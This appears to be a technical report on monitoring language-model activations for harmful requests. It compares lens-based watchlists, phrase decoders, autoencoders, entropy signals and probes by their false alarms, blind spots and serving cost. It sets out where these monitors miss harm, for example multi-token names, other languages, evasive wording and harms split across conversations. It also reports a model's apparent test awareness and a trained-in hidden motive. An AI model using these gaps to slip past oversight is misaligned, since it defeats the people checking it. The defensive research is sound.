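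Mean pooling can also perform badly on short prompts. Liu and colleagues found that averaging activations over the prompt gave only 33% accuracy on disguised sexual prompts, about 60 percentage points less than reading the last token. They attribute the drop to dilution, but that can't be the whole explanation. A binary classifier that is right only a third of the time would do better if it reversed every answer, so averaging must also have pushed it toward the wrong answer.

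### Every extra reading is another chance of a false alarm

Call each combination of one layer and one token position a cell. Suppose a watchlist word appears by accident in one cell per 100,000, and a single hit raises the alarm. If the cells are independent, the chance of at least one accidental hit in N cells is

`1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N`

| What the monitor reads | Cells | Chance of a false alarm |
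| --- | --- | --- |
| One token, one layer | 1 | 0.001% |
| One token, 30 layers | 30 | 0.03% |
| 500 tokens, one layer | 500 | 0.5% |
| 500 tokens, the middle 16 of 30 layers | 8,000 | 8% |
| 500 tokens, 30 layers | 15,000 | 14% |
| 900,000 tokens, one layer | 900,000 | over 99.9% |

An error rate that seems tiny for one cell therefore gives a 14% chance of flagging a harmless exchange of ordinary length. Skipping the noisy early layers and the last few layers nearly halves the number of cells and should lose little useful information.

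Neighbouring cells tend to share top words, so real cells aren't independent, and this usually lowers the chance of a false alarm. With 15,000 cells, the average number of accidental hits per exchange is 0.15 whether or not the cells are correlated. If hits come in clusters of ten, there are an average of only 0.015 clusters per exchange, and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1.5%. If every cell always showed the word at the same time, the chance would be 0.001%, the same as for a single cell. Correlation can't raise the chance much above its value for independent cells, because it can never exceed 15%.

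But correlation also makes it less useful to wait for more hits. If the cells are independent, requiring three hits instead of one lowers the false-alarm rate from 14% to 0.05%. If hits come in clusters of ten, the rate stays at 1.5%, because every false cluster contains enough hits to raise the alarm. To lower it, the operator would have to require hits in separate parts of the exchange.

Accidental hits may also be concentrated in certain exchanges. If they all fell in the 1% of exchanges that are about toxicology, those exchanges would average about 15 hits each. The monitor would flag nearly all of those exchanges and no others, so its overall false-positive rate would be about 1%.

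An operator can't work out the false-alarm rate for a whole exchange from the rate for a single cell (one layer at one token position) without knowing how false alarms cluster across cells. The harmless sample used to set the threshold should therefore contain complete exchanges, including some as long as those the monitor will read.

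## What happens when a harm has no single-token name?

A lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so a watchlist can only contain concepts with a one-token name. Other harms may appear in the readout as a fragment, as a word in a language the list doesn't cover, or not at all. Newer methods decode activations into phrases or whole sentences, but their main tests measure how well they recover concepts, not how well they catch harmful requests at a low false-alarm rate. With enough labelled examples, a probe can learn almost any category, named or not, but it may miss kinds of harm absent from its training data.

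### Five ways a word list can miss a harm

| Gap | Example | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The name is split into several tokens | "blackmail" | The readout shows "black" |
| The first token is ambiguous | "black" | It also begins "black hole" and "black coffee" |
| The word appears in another language | 伦敦 instead of "London" | An English list has no match |
| The user avoids the usual words | A riddle whose answer is a recipe for acid | The lens helps only if the model forms the missing word |
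| The harm develops over many turns | An adult slowly winning a child's trust in order to abuse them | Each message may look innocent |

In Anthropic's own blackmail test, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the top J-lens tokens at one point were "black" and "ext", and a reader had to recognise "black" as the start of "blackmail". Similarly, "prompt injection" appeared as two separate words. On 126 prompts that required the model to work out an unstated concept, the J-lens did well when the concept's name was a single token and much worse as the name got longer. Averaging the scores of the name's tokens didn't help. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, notes that the logit lens and tuned lens have the same limitation, so switching between these lenses won't solve it.

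An operator could add "black" to the list, but the monitor would then also flag text about black holes and black coffee. It may be better to list related words that have their own tokens, such as "leverage" and "threatening", which also appeared in the readout in the blackmail test.

General words about risk can also cover harms that nobody thought to list. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and reported that the pain was gone. At 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the readout included "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the end of the message. At 1,000 mg, it included "safe". The user hadn't described the dose as dangerous, so the model inferred the danger itself. A list of such words can only catch a harm if the model identifies it as dangerous.

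The lack of a single-token name is a particular problem for harms that develop slowly. An activation late in a conversation can include information from earlier turns, so a word for grooming could eventually appear in the logit-lens output if the model detected the pattern. But if a user asks where to buy one chemical, how to store another and how to ventilate a shed, each in a separate conversation, no activation contains information about all three steps. Neither a watchlist nor a probe can then detect the combination unless the operator links the conversations.

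### Template Lens: a direction for each listed word

Gurnee and colleagues built the Template Lens to decode words and short phrases of any length. They started with a list of about 12,700 common words. For each one, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally complete, without using the word itself. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged its activations at the last position. They then computed a direction for each word w:

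`t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)`

Here μ_w is the average activation for that word's passages, μ is the average over all the passages, Σ is the covariance matrix and λ is a small constant. The regularised probe in the earlier example of topic and style used the same formula, so the Template Lens is a large collection of probes, each trained to recognise when the model is about to write a particular word. Claude's passages are the labelled examples, so nobody has to label any harm.

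In the blackmail test, the Template Lens decoded the full word "blackmail". Its accuracy stayed roughly constant as names got longer. However, like the tuned lens, it sometimes predicted the model's final answer from early layers. A few words also ranked highly in many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, and putting any of them on a watchlist would cause constant false alarms.

Someone has to choose the words or phrases in advance, and each takes a few hundred runs of the model. This seriously limits open-ended research but matters less for a watchlist, which might need only a hundred phrases. A more basic problem is that a template for "grooming" detects when the model is about to write that word, so it could flag a summary of a child-protection policy and miss a conversation in which an adult is manipulating a child.

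### Concept Lens: proposing and scoring phrases

The Concept Lens, developed by Gong and colleagues, doesn't need a fixed list. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B has to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and to find it the model should first work out "black hole". At layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. The Concept Lens recovers the full phrase in three steps:

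1. It takes tokens from the J-lens ranking as possible first tokens of a concept. It gives the model the original prompt with each of these tokens and lets the model complete the phrase, so "black" can lead to "black hole".
2. It inserts each candidate phrase into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then gives the capital of France. The sentence about France never changes, so differences in its activations come from the candidate. A weighted average of these activations, minus their usual values, gives the candidate's direction.
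3. It converts this direction to the layer being read and measures how closely it matches the original activation. Phrases and single tokens then compete in one ranking.

Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts, each requiring an unstated concept of two to four tokens. They counted a prompt as a success if the concept ranked in the top ten at any middle layer. They gave the Template Lens a list of 38,400 concepts, three times the usual size. The table gives averages over five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

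| Method | Target among the candidates | Target in the top ten | Target in the top ten when the researchers supplied it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

The main bottleneck is finding the right candidate. With the J-lens, the first step never proposed the target phrase for 56% of the prompts, so the later steps couldn't rank it. When the researchers added the target to the candidates, it usually ranked highly. Completing a phrase was also fairly easy, since the models got the rest of the name right 89.9% of the time when given the prompt and the correct first token.

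Candidates can also come from the prompt, which the model sees along with the lens output. When Gong and colleagues had the models propose concepts from the prompt alone, the candidates included the target 54% of the time on average, compared with 62% when the R-lens supplied first tokens. On one of the five models, the prompt alone worked better. But the scores depend on the activation. On Qwen3.6-27B, keeping the same candidates but replacing the activation with one from a similar prompt about a different concept cut the share of targets in the top ten from 68.9% to 3.6%.

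The method also partly solves the problem of ambiguous first tokens. Among 37 pairs of concepts that began with the same token, the Concept Lens preferred the right concept for both prompts in 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model. Random guessing would succeed in about nine.

A harm monitor could avoid the bottleneck because its operator can write the phrases in advance. A phrase's direction depends only on the phrase and the model, so the operator could compute it once and add it to an ordinary watchlist. In that case, the last column of the table is a better guide than the middle one, but it doesn't measure false alarms.

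The method may also be sensitive to wording. When Gong and colleagues rephrased 1,518 of the prompts as questions or instructions, the J-lens version put the target in Qwen3-14B's top ten only 0.3% to 4.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the original set. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate was still 43% to 56%. The researchers suggest that the Qwen model may not have formed the intermediate concept under the new wording. Because users phrase requests differently, a monitor would need testing on many different wordings.

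### From phrases to full descriptions

The Oracle Lens, also from Gurnee and colleagues, produces phrases without a fixed list or a first-token clue. It needs two extra models, a reconstructor and an oracle. The reconstructor learns to turn any phrase into the kind of direction that the Template Lens would give it. The researchers then freeze the reconstructor and train the oracle with reinforcement learning, using a reward that is higher when the directions for the oracle's phrases add up to something closer to the original activation.

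In the blackmail test, the Oracle Lens produced "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him" at a harmless word in an email's sign-off. These phrases show how the concepts relate, unlike an unordered list containing "affair" and "leverage". However, the phrases accounted for only 31% of the variance in the rescaled activations.

Gong and colleagues compared the setup each of the three lenses requires for Qwen3.6-27B. GPU time is in hours on one Nvidia A100, and the first two rows exclude fitting the J-lens that both methods use.

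| Method | What someone must prepare | GPU time | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept Lens | Settings calibrated on 300 single-token words | Up to 0.1 hours | 5 GiB |
| Template Lens | Passages and a direction for each listed concept | 20–30 hours, plus $1,500–$2,000 for the passages | 43 GiB |
| Oracle Lens | Two trained models and a dictionary, for one layer | An estimated 2,000–4,000 hours | 169 GiB |

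The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues go further and describe an activation in ordinary English. One model, the verbaliser, writes the description, and a second rebuilds the activation from it. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the second model is a copy of the original model, cut off after the layer being read. Training was unstable when both models started as plain copies, so they first learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

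These descriptions can express things that are hard to reduce to a word. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions for 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark indicated that Claude was aware it was being tested, compared with fewer than 1% of real conversations. Anthropic also tested the method on a model trained to have a hidden motive. An auditor discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them.

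The descriptions also contain many invented details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. For all four, more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had read. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three wrong names.

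The descriptions were still informative. A separate language model given only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. The 75% figure may also overstate the problem, because a correct claim about the model's unstated reasoning would count as unsupported. But when Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, they found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The reward favours any wording that helps rebuild the activation, true or not. A different reward limited the increase but didn't remove it.

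A monitor that searched these descriptions for "poison" could raise a false alarm because the verbaliser had hallucinated a poison. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and checks them with other methods. It also considers the autoencoders impractical for reading every token of a long transcript, since the verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation. An operator could still use them to investigate a few activations that a less compute-intensive monitor had flagged.

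### The lens's fitting language changes the words

The language of the text used to fit a lens can change which word a concept appears under, even when the concept has a one-token name. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted separate J-lenses on English and Chinese text and used both to read the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens ranked "London" first and the Chinese-fitted lens ranked 伦敦 first.

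On Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses had different top tokens for 64% to 100% of the 80 prompts, depending on the layer. When the researchers refitted a lens on different text in the same language, the top token changed for only 1% to 10% of prompts. English and German share an alphabet, but their lenses on Qwen3.5-9B still had different top tokens for up to 87% of prompts.

In many cases the meaning probably changed much less than the word. He, Shen and colleagues broke each token's score into contributions from features, which are directions that related tokens share. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top scores on 75%.

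For an English watchlist, the safest choice is a lens fitted on English text, plus translations of the most important words, since fitting on English doesn't guarantee English readouts. An operator who refits the lens on other text should also retest the list and reset the threshold. The effect on a real watchlist may be smaller than in these figures, because the study compared only the top token, and "London" could still be in the top ten when 伦敦 is first. The plain logit lens avoids this problem because it isn't fitted on any text, but its readouts are useful at fewer layers.

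The same features can help with words that have several meanings. "Bug" has one row in the unembedding matrix, whether it refers to an insect or a software fault. He, Shen and colleagues used labelled sentences to choose eight features for each meaning of 20 ambiguous words. These features identified the right meaning about 90% of the time in one Qwen model and 92% in another. A simple classifier trained on the full vector that the lens passes to the unembedding matrix scored 96% and 97%, so there may be little reason to go through the vocabulary when labels are available.

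### Using uncertainty in place of words

A monitor can also ignore which words a lens produces and measure how evenly it spreads probability over them. The usual measure is entropy:

`H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)`

If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39. If one has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens at each position of a prompt and calculated the entropy of the resulting token distribution. They tested eight layers in each of three models, using harmful requests from three public collections. The average entropy across a prompt was a weak indicator of whether the prompt was harmful. The trend in entropy from the start of the prompt to the end was a better one, especially in the middle layers.

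Suppose the entropies at four positions are 5.0, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.1 for one prompt, and 4.1, 4.7, 4.6 and 5.0 for another. Both average 4.6. Kendall's tau, one of the researchers' measures, is the share of position pairs in which entropy rises from the earlier position to the later one, minus the share in which it falls. Entropy falls in five of the six pairs in the first prompt, so its score is −0.67, while the second prompt scores +0.67.

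This approach needs no word list, so in principle it can flag harms with no name. It isn't fully zero-shot, because the trend for harmful prompts fell in Llama and Qwen but rose in Gemma, and the researchers needed held-out data to find the direction for each model.

The method was also worse at separating harmful prompts from JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful requests in style, than from ordinary harmless prompts. This suggests that the trend partly reflects how a request is written. A reviewer couldn't tell from an alarm what harm was suspected. Nikolenko and colleagues present the results as a description of the signal, not as a finished detector.

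### What a probe can learn without a name

A probe can detect information that a model uses, such as the tense of a passage, even when no name for that information appears in a lens readout. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise past-tense sentences, then removed the part of the probe that overlapped with the strongest J-lens directions. A past-tense sentence still raised the probe's score by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

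A probe for grooming could use the same kind of hidden information. It would need labelled conversations that include the slow build-up, as well as harmless conversations between adults and children. The labels would have to cover whole conversations, since the harm might not be visible in any single message.

Training on one harm doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch another. Suppose harmful activations of the kind in the training data average three standard deviations from harmless ones, and the probe has learned exactly that direction. A new kind of harm shifts activations just as far but at an angle θ to it. If the activations vary equally in all directions, the probe's separation for the new harm is 3 cos θ, with these results:

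| Angle between new and known harm | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 0.98 | 75% |
| 45° | 0.93 | 42% |
| 60° | 0.86 | 20% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 1% |

An AUROC of 0.86 on a new harm may look acceptable, but the probe would miss four cases in five at that threshold.

Shah and colleagues trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, and their results suggest the angles could be small. In every layer but one of Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared weights of the 55 probes. If the probes had weights of equal size, a typical one would be within about 13 degrees of that shared direction. A probe for weapons might then also detect employment scams.

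However, the shared direction may reflect something other than harm. Every probe used harmless prompts from the same collection of everyday instructions, so all 55 could have learned to distinguish that collection from the harmful one. The highest-scoring words support this suspicion, since "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "Talal" were in the top ten for both the weapons probe and the data-theft probe, though none of them names a weapon or a theft.

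The combined probes also did much worse on unfamiliar data, but that test changed the source and style of the prompts as well as the harms, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from new kinds of harm. A cleaner test would train a probe on 54 of the 55 categories, measure its recall on the one left out at a fixed false-positive rate, and repeat this for each category. The harmless prompts would need to match the harmful ones in topic and style, or the probe could score well by detecting which dataset a prompt came from.

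## What does each cost to run?

A linear probe adds almost no computation to running a model. A watchlist monitor can add nearly as little if it scores only the listed words, but ranking them against the whole vocabulary at every token can take more computation than the model itself. In real serving systems, most of the overhead comes from moving activations and waiting for scores. Reviewing alarms can cost more than the computing.

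### Counting the operations

A model with 8 billion parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so a forward pass takes about 16 billion operations per token. If the model's activations have 4,096 numbers each, a probe multiplies those numbers by 4,096 weights and adds up the results, which takes about 8,000 operations. A full J-lens readout multiplies the activation by the matrix J (34 million operations) and then by the unembedding matrix (1.05 billion operations for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens).

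| Monitor | Operations per layer and token | Cost of reading 20 layers, as a share of the forward pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 8,000 | 0.001% |
| 200 stored watchlist directions | 1.6 million | 0.2% |
| 200 stored directions, exact normalisation | 35 million | 4.4% |
| Full logit-lens readout | 1.05 billion | 131% |
| Full J-lens readout | 1.08 billion | 135% |

The stored directions are the vectors d_w from the comparison with probes. They don't depend on the activation, so an operator only has to compute them once. For 200 words and 20 layers, they take about 33 MB. If the operator averages them into a single direction per layer, the watchlist needs exactly as much compute and memory as a probe.

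*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's post on the forum LessWrong, compared these options on GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters. A full readout of one layer took 17% as many operations as the forward pass, and reading all 24 layers took about four times as many. Scoring 1,000 stored words at five layers took less than 2% as many. Scoring 100 words added only 0.17% to the operations but slowed the model by about 1.2%, because starting any extra job on a GPU takes time. Full readouts slowed the model much less than expected from their operation counts, probably because the GPU was serving one user and had spare capacity.

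### Why a cheap watchlist has to give up ranks

Confirming that "poison" ranks second requires comparing its score with those of all 127,999 other tokens, so top-k rules and both kinds of count need the whole vocabulary. Sampling doesn't help much, because 2,000 random tokens include only one for every 64 ranks, too few to distinguish second place from thirtieth.

Log-probability mass also needs every token, because the softmax has to be taken over the whole vocabulary. If it were applied only to the listed words, their probabilities would always add up to 1. As *Anthropic's J-Lens* points out, a monitor for violence would then give some violent word a high probability even when a user asks about the weather in London.

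Subtracting the control mass avoids the problem, because the softmax's sum over the vocabulary cancels and leaves

`score = log Σ exp(d_w·h / r) − log Σ exp(d_c·h / r)`

Here w ranges over the watchlist and c over the control words. The monitor still needs r, the root-mean-square size of J h, and computing it exactly takes another 34 million operations per layer. Compressing J would save less than half of these operations if J is as hard to compress as it was on GPT-2 medium, where capturing 90% of its variance took 562 to 858 of its 1,024 dimensions.

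Dividing by the length of the original activation takes far fewer operations, about 8,000. *HERALD* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) does this in a harm detector that compares the activation at each layer with a trained direction. The division raised F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, by 1.2 to 1.5 points on three models. The directions came from labelled data, so the gain might differ for a watchlist.

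Ranks take a lot of compute only when the monitor reads every token, so an operator who wants them can read fewer. The word-based detector in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* takes full readouts at up to 26 positions: four in the suspicious text, two at the start of the reply and the first 20 tokens of the response. At 20 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, that would add about 3.5% to the compute for a 1,000-token exchange. A full readout at only the last token of the prompt would add about 0.1%.

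### Fitting a lens or training a probe

Building the J-lens takes a lot of compute, but only once. For each passage, the recipe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* runs one backward pass through the model for every number in the final activation, which comes to 4,096 passes for the 8-billion-parameter model. A fixed watchlist can skip most of these, because backpropagation can start from each word's row of the unembedding matrix, multiplied by the normalisation gains. It can even start from the average of the watchlist rows minus the average of the control rows.

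The table gives rough times for a GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second, with passages of 128 tokens. Real runs would often be slower.

| Job | Passes through the model | GPU time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full J-lens, 1,000 passages | 4,096 backward per passage | 12 hours |
| Full J-lens, 10 passages | 4,096 backward per passage | 7 minutes |
| 200 word directions, 1,000 passages | 200 backward per passage | 34 minutes |
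| One combined direction, 1,000 passages | 1 backward per passage | 20 seconds |
| Activations for a probe, 2,000 examples | 1 forward per example | 20 seconds |

The shortcuts make the watchlist harder to change, because each new word requires more backward passes. A reviewer also can't tell from the combined direction which word triggered the flag.

Fitting a lens for GPT-2 medium on 100 passages took 40 minutes with a small Nvidia L4 GPU. The error fell with the square root of the number of passages, so using ten times as many would cut it to about a third. Layer 4 had roughly four times the error of layer 20, so it would need about 16 times as many passages to match it. Backpropagation also has to pass through every later layer to reach an early one. By the post's timings, skipping the first 38% of layers, where readouts are mostly noise, would save over a third of the fitting time.

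The cost rises with the model's size and the width of its activations. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* describes a lens for Inkling, a Thinking Machines model with about 950 billion parameters. Fitting the lens on 250 passages took 18.6 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs, or about 300 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is around $900.

Users of popular open models may not need to fit a lens themselves. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *jspace-lenses* provides one for Llama 3.1 8B, fitted with 32 random projections per passage instead of 4,096 separate backward passes, which is much faster but gives a noisier estimate from each passage.

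A probe needs little computing to train, but someone has to supply the labels. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) trained toxicity probes for five layers of GPT-2 on a sample of 2,000 labelled comments. Each run took about four minutes on a laptop, almost all of it spent collecting activations. Labelling 2,000 new examples by hand at two minutes each would take about 67 hours. Synthetic data removes most of this work, but a large dataset can still take a lot of computing to process. The training set for the cyber-misuse probe built by Alfano and colleagues contains 2.1 billion tokens, and passing them through Beam once would take roughly 135 GPU-hours at the rate assumed above.

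When the model changes, a developer can retrain the probe on the old labels, but a watchlist may need a new lens. Yang and colleagues fitted a lens to every checkpoint they measured, whereas *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* fitted one lens to the original model, using 24 short texts, and applied it to all the modified versions. Reusing a lens saves time, but the readout may then change only because the lens no longer fits. Refitting on a few dozen passages takes little compute for an 8-billion-parameter model, so there is little reason to take that risk. The operator has to set a new threshold for either monitor.

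### Overhead in real serving systems

Operation counts leave out the work of accessing the activations. A serving system processes many users' tokens together and discards most intermediate results as soon as it can. For 20 layers of the example model, the activations take up 164 KB per token. At 20,000 tokens per second, exporting them all would move 3.3 GB per second. Exporting only the probe scores would move less than 2 MB per second, so it is much better to compute the scores on the GPU.

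Some uses do need the full activations. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies them into a separate GPU buffer and moves them to ordinary memory in the background. It slowed batch jobs by 0.4% to 6.8% and live serving under moderate load by about 6%. Comparable tools added 2 to 15 times as much delay. If activations arrive faster than the connection can carry them, the operator must choose between slowing the model down and leaving some requests unmonitored.

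Khatri's *Undercurrent*, an open-source library released in November 2026, can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe makes the model wait for its score, so it can stop the answer before the next token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model without delaying it, but can't stop the answer.

Fast probes slow the model only slightly. With GPT-2 on a laptop processor, eight inline probes, each a small neural network, added 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds. Khatri also tested a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation. Running it asynchronously didn't change the model's speed, but the probe processed only about half of the activations. When the model had to wait for the probe, the probe processed every activation, but the model generated 53% fewer tokens per second.

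Khatri reports no GPU measurements, and each step is much shorter on a GPU. If a step took 10 milliseconds, the same 1.28 milliseconds would add 13%. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, an inline probe that waits for its score also delays every other user in the batch. The model usually writes at least one more token before it stops. The library's vLLM version also has to turn off CUDA graphs, which speed up generation by replaying a recorded sequence of GPU operations. Goodfire also turned them off when it captured activations from Kimi K2 Thinking on eight GPUs, according to its *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*. Goodfire only needed to read prompts, where CUDA graphs matter less.

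Alfano and colleagues tested their probe under more realistic conditions, with up to 64 users sharing Beam on four large GPUs. The system released each token only after the probe had scored it. The table gives the results for 64 users.

| Setup | Loss of output | Median time for a full response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No probe | – | 3.16 seconds |
| Probe shares one of the four GPUs | 4.8% | 3.72 seconds |
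| Probe has a fifth GPU | 0.6% | 3.50 seconds |

The probe uses about 688,000 operations per token and Beam uses about 46 billion, so the probe adds 0.0015% to the arithmetic. But when it shares a GPU, it reduces output by thousands of times that percentage, mainly because of scheduling and waiting. A watchlist that scored every token and held back the text would have the same problem. Sharing a GPU also raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on the fifth GPU nearly eliminates the lost output, but output per GPU falls by about 20%, so this makes financial sense only if that GPU can also score traffic from other copies of the model.

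### How much cheaper is this than a separate classifier?

A separate safety model has to process the text again from the beginning and needs its own memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) added probes to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the system used 6.5 to 7.0 GB of GPU memory. Running a separate guard model before the Llama model raised this to between 8.0 and 22.8 GB, depending on the guard.

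In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared the costs more systematically in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained several monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to detect requests for help with biological weapons. A linear probe that averaged its scores over recent tokens did better than a separate classifier costing 2% as much as the main model, but worse than one costing 9%. They estimated the probe's cost at 0.1%. A retrained copy of the model's last layer, with an estimated cost of 4.25%, worked about as well as a separate classifier costing 25%. Both estimates are only illustrative because the model's design is confidential. No one had yet attacked these monitors directly, so their advantage could shrink against an attacker who knew about them.

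The study also tested systems in which a cheap monitor decides what a more expensive one reads. The total cost is

`total = first stage + f × second stage`

where f is the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. If a probe costs 0.1% of the main model, the second stage costs as much as the model itself and f is 5%, the total is 5.1%. Replacing the probe with a watchlist that uses stored directions would raise it to 5.2%, and a full J-lens readout at every token and 20 layers would raise it to 140%. Once the first stage is this cheap, lowering its false-alarm rate saves far more than making it cheaper still. In the study, the best two-stage systems cut the cost of using the large classifier alone by more than ten times with little loss of accuracy.

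### The cost of reviewing alarms

Human review of false alarms costs more than running either monitor. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model handles a million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, which takes 220 GPU-hours at $3 an hour, or $660. If running time rose in proportion to the operation counts, stored watchlist directions would add about $1 and full J-lens readouts about $890. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and reviewing each for two minutes at $60 an hour would add $2,000. Using a watchlist instead of full readouts would cost more overall if it raised the false-positive rate by 0.05 percentage points, because the extra reviews would cost about $1,000. With a larger model, computing makes up more of the total.

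A decoded word could shorten each review by telling the reviewer what to look for. None of the watchlist and probe studies discussed here timed reviewers with and without the word, so there is no evidence yet that it does. If it let reviewers dismiss half of the false alarms in 30 seconds instead of two minutes, reviewing 1,000 alarms would take 21 hours instead of 33. A probe that halved the number of false alarms would cut the total to 17 hours.

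An ambiguous word, such as "black" or "fake" in Anthropic's tests, could also slow a reviewer down or mislead them.

A reviewer can get a decoded word without a watchlist. When a probe raises an alarm, the system can apply the J-lens to the activation that triggered it. Reading 20 layers at that one position takes little more compute than generating a single token, so the operator can calculate full ranks for every alarm.
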